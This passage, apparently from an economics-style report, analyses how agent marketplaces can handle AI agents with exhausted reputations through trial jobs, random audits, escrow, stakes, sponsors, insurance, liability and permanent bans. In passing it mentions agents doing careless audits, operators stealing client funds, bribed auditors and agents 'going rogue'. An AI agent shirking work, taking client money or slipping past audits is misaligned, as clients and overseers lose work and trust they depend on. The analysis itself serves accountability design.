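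If the market uses programs where only a tenth as much is at stake, the net loss falls to $240. Checking the 180 results at $2 each adds $360, for a total of $600, or $15 for each agent that returns to good standing. Each of those agents can then expect $120 in future profits. If only five of the 100 pass, the cost rises to $190 per recovered agent, and the scheme is probably not worth running unless good auditors are scarce.

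Small trial jobs also limit the temptation to steal. If trials occur in half of all periods, passing the first of three is worth about $48 to the auditing agent's operator. If that trial gave the agent access to more than $48 of the client's money, the operator would gain more by stealing it and accepting exclusion.

No single client has much reason to bear these costs. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) tested what happens when someone does. On oDesk, a website for remote work, 3,767 people applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs at $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of them at random and rated them publicly. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers among them earned about three times as much as similar workers who had not been hired.

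In Pallais's experiment, being hired didn't help workers until their ratings appeared, which suggests that employers valued the information in the ratings rather than the work experience. Pallais estimates that the benefits to the market exceeded the cost, even though the experimental jobs produced nothing usable. But these workers had short records rather than bad ones, and a larger share of agents with exhausted trust would probably fail a trial job.

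The operator can pay instead. In the example, a $6 fee from each of the 100 agents would cover the $600. The fee would also discourage operators from entering agents they expected to fail, which would reduce the cost further. The market would also need to limit how many names one operator can enter, because an operator with twenty bad agents could otherwise keep trying until one passed by luck.

### Random audits

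Some agents, such as a data agent that sells answers to scripts, have plenty of clients but hardly any ratings. The market can check a random sample of their ordinary work.

Environmental regulators combine such audits with a form of probation. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, explains a scheme that Harrington proposed in 1988. The regulator inspects most firms rarely. A firm that fails an inspection moves to a target group with frequent inspections and larger fines, and can return after it passes one. Because passing lets a firm leave the target group as well as avoid a fine, the firm may comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine.

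Friesen's own version is cheaper. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random, inspects only the firms in it, and releases a firm only after it passes. But even certain inspection won't make a firm comply if compliance costs too much compared with the largest possible fine. Targeting also has no advantage when the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time, because the target group is no threat to a firm that always complies.

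Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's scheme on 114 students. They inspected half of the target group in each period and fined violators 300 experimental dollars. The table shows how often students in that group broke the rules.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of release after a pass | 90% chance of release |
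|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 18% |
| 200 | 49% | 37% |
| 375 | 81% | 64% |

A better chance of release from the target group reduced violations at every compliance cost. Costs of 200 and 375 were higher than the expected fine of 150, so the fine alone gave students no reason to comply. Outside the target group, students facing these costs broke the rules 86% to 93% of the time. Much of the reward for passing an inspection was the freedom to cheat afterwards. An agent market can't offer that reward, since its clients rely on agents in good standing, but it can offer more business.

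Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, use evidence from real polluters to estimate that, with fines held constant, damage from air pollution would rise by 164% if the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly.

Auditing software can be cheaper than inspecting a factory. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which randomly chosen computers repeat a sample of an operator's work. These audits carry no penalty, but if someone formally disputes a result, a committee repeats the work and can take the operator's stake. Because the method requires the repeated output to match the original exactly, it can show that an operator offering security audits ran the model it promised, but not that the model found the flaws.

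In simulations, *AME* (2026) finds that a larger stake can make up for fewer audits, but only to a point. When audits cover less than 5% of the work, even a stake of 15 times the reward doesn't make honest conduct 99% likely. Adding a reputation system had about the same effect as auditing more often. Agents with exhausted trust lack the incentive that reputation provides, so a market probably has to audit them more often than others.

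Operators can bribe human or AI auditors, so auditors need incentives too. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates committees that vote on whether add-ons for language models are safe, and fines members who vote against the final result. With a penalty setting of 1.5, members who were right only 65% of the time still made a profit. A setting of 2 worked best, and much higher ones would discourage honest members from taking difficult cases. Because members are fined for disagreeing with the result, they may also vote for whatever they expect the others to choose.

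### Escrow and stakes

Escrow can discipline even an agent with no future jobs, such as a booking agent in its last week, because payment depends on the current job. If a code audit sells for $20 and doing it carefully costs the auditor $8, care is worthwhile when the evaluator catches at least 40% of careless audits before releasing the fee. A client could reach that rate by planting a few known flaws in the code and withholding payment if the auditor misses them.

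The client usually pays for the check, and the operator waits for its money. Releasing part of the fee months later would give real flaws time to appear, but honest operators would also have to wait. Escrow also fails if the agent's operator secretly controls the evaluator.

A stake can penalize carelessness that clients discover after they have paid. As with refunds, $32 is enough to make care worthwhile if clients eventually detect one careless audit in four. But a $32 stake doesn't keep incompetent agents out. An agent that can't find flaws would collect the $20 fee and lose an average of $8 of its stake, so its operator would still make $12 per job. Such an agent would lose money on average only if the stake exceeded $80.

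*AgentReputation* (2026) proposes larger stakes where the evidence about an agent is weak. In its example, an agent has done 500 debugging tasks but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. A client that needs a security audit can reject the agent or require a high stake as a risk premium. For an agent with exhausted trust, posting a high stake may be the only way to get a client, but an operator with little income may be unable to raise the money. Stakes also encourage false complaints if the client receives what the agent forfeits.

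A client could ask for proof instead of money. CCTI, a research centre that opened in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from a British government agency, is developing cryptographic proofs that let an agent back up a claim without revealing confidential records. An auditor's operator might use one to show that it has reserved enough computing capacity, which would remove the main cause of the reputation trap. But the proof wouldn't show that the agent used that capacity on a given job.

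### Sponsors and insurers

An agent with no reputation to lose can be backed by someone who has one. In *Landing The First Job*, Stanton and Thomas (2014) studied small agencies on oDesk, mostly founded by successful workers, that vouched for newcomers in return for a share of their pay. Inexperienced workers with an agency were at least 75% more likely to find work than similar workers without one, and their starting pay was 20% higher. Agencies were most common in technical fields, where employers often can't judge the work until the project is finished.

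Employers had some reason to believe the agencies. An agency's score permanently included the ratings of all its past and present members, and agencies that received bad ratings became much less likely to take on new people. However, an agency could remove ratings from a member's profile, so an employer had to check the agency's score to see the effect of the bad ones. On an open registry, an operator could also set up a sponsor to vouch for its own agents, so a sponsor's endorsement is credible only to the extent that the sponsor would lose something by being wrong.

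An insurer has money at risk instead of a reputation. As Shavell pointed out, this helps when an operator couldn't pay for the harm its agent might do, provided the insurer can observe precautions. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a start-up called Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk itself. The operator's premium can rise after each claim, which would give an agent with a worthless score a new reason to be careful. An operator could hide a bad claims history by changing insurers, unless insurers share their records.

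The market for insuring AI agents is still young. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell introduced separate liability cover for small firms' AI agents in November 2026, as exclusions for AI spread through standard policies. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, 2026) describes insurers still unsure whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under their policies, and who is liable for the losses it causes.

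### Operator liability

Liability can deter an operator that is about to retire an agent or has given up on the agent's score, because it puts the operator's other assets at risk. But victims must pay to bring a case, so suing over a cheap audit is not worthwhile. Operators can also avoid liability by staying anonymous or by putting each agent in a company with no assets.

European law covers only part of the problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that an EU directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people, even if the company wasn't at fault. Member states have to adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover lost money, so a shop that lost its takings because an auditor missed a flaw would have to rely on its contract or on other laws. The contract may not help. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses caused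 by its AI agent with the client.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while centre-right members opposed more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### When exclusion should be permanent

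For some jobs, no trial can provide enough evidence. Suppose an agent controls drug pumps in a hospital, a failure would cost $10 million, and using this agent instead of the next best one saves $100 per job. The saving is worthwhile only if the agent adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure per job. After $n$ jobs without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, so it would need 300,000 jobs without a failure. Smaller trials may not help, because they may never produce the conditions in which the agent fails.

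The same arithmetic applies to agents that have never failed, so this kind of work needs safeguards that don't depend on an agent's record. But a hospital that has seen one agent fail and can use another has no good reason to use the failed one again.

Permanent exclusion also makes sense when bad conduct comes from a defect that the operator's incentives can't change. If a model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, more careful work won't help, and trials only add to the cost. The market should exclude the model from work that depends on recognising such flaws, but let the operator apply for a trial with a better model. If the operator is dishonest, replacing the model doesn't solve the problem, so the exclusion has to cover the operator's other agents and any new names it uses.

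The threat of permanent exclusion can also be a strong deterrent. Cason and Gangadharan cite a 1984 model by Greenberg in which a third group that firms can never leave greatly reduces violations. They add that if inspectors sometimes fail a firm that has complied, every firm eventually ends up in that group. Similarly, a limit of one bad mark eventually excludes almost every honest agent. A market should therefore reserve permanent bans for misconduct it can prove, such as transferring a client's money to the operator's own wallet, and use probation for disputes about work quality.
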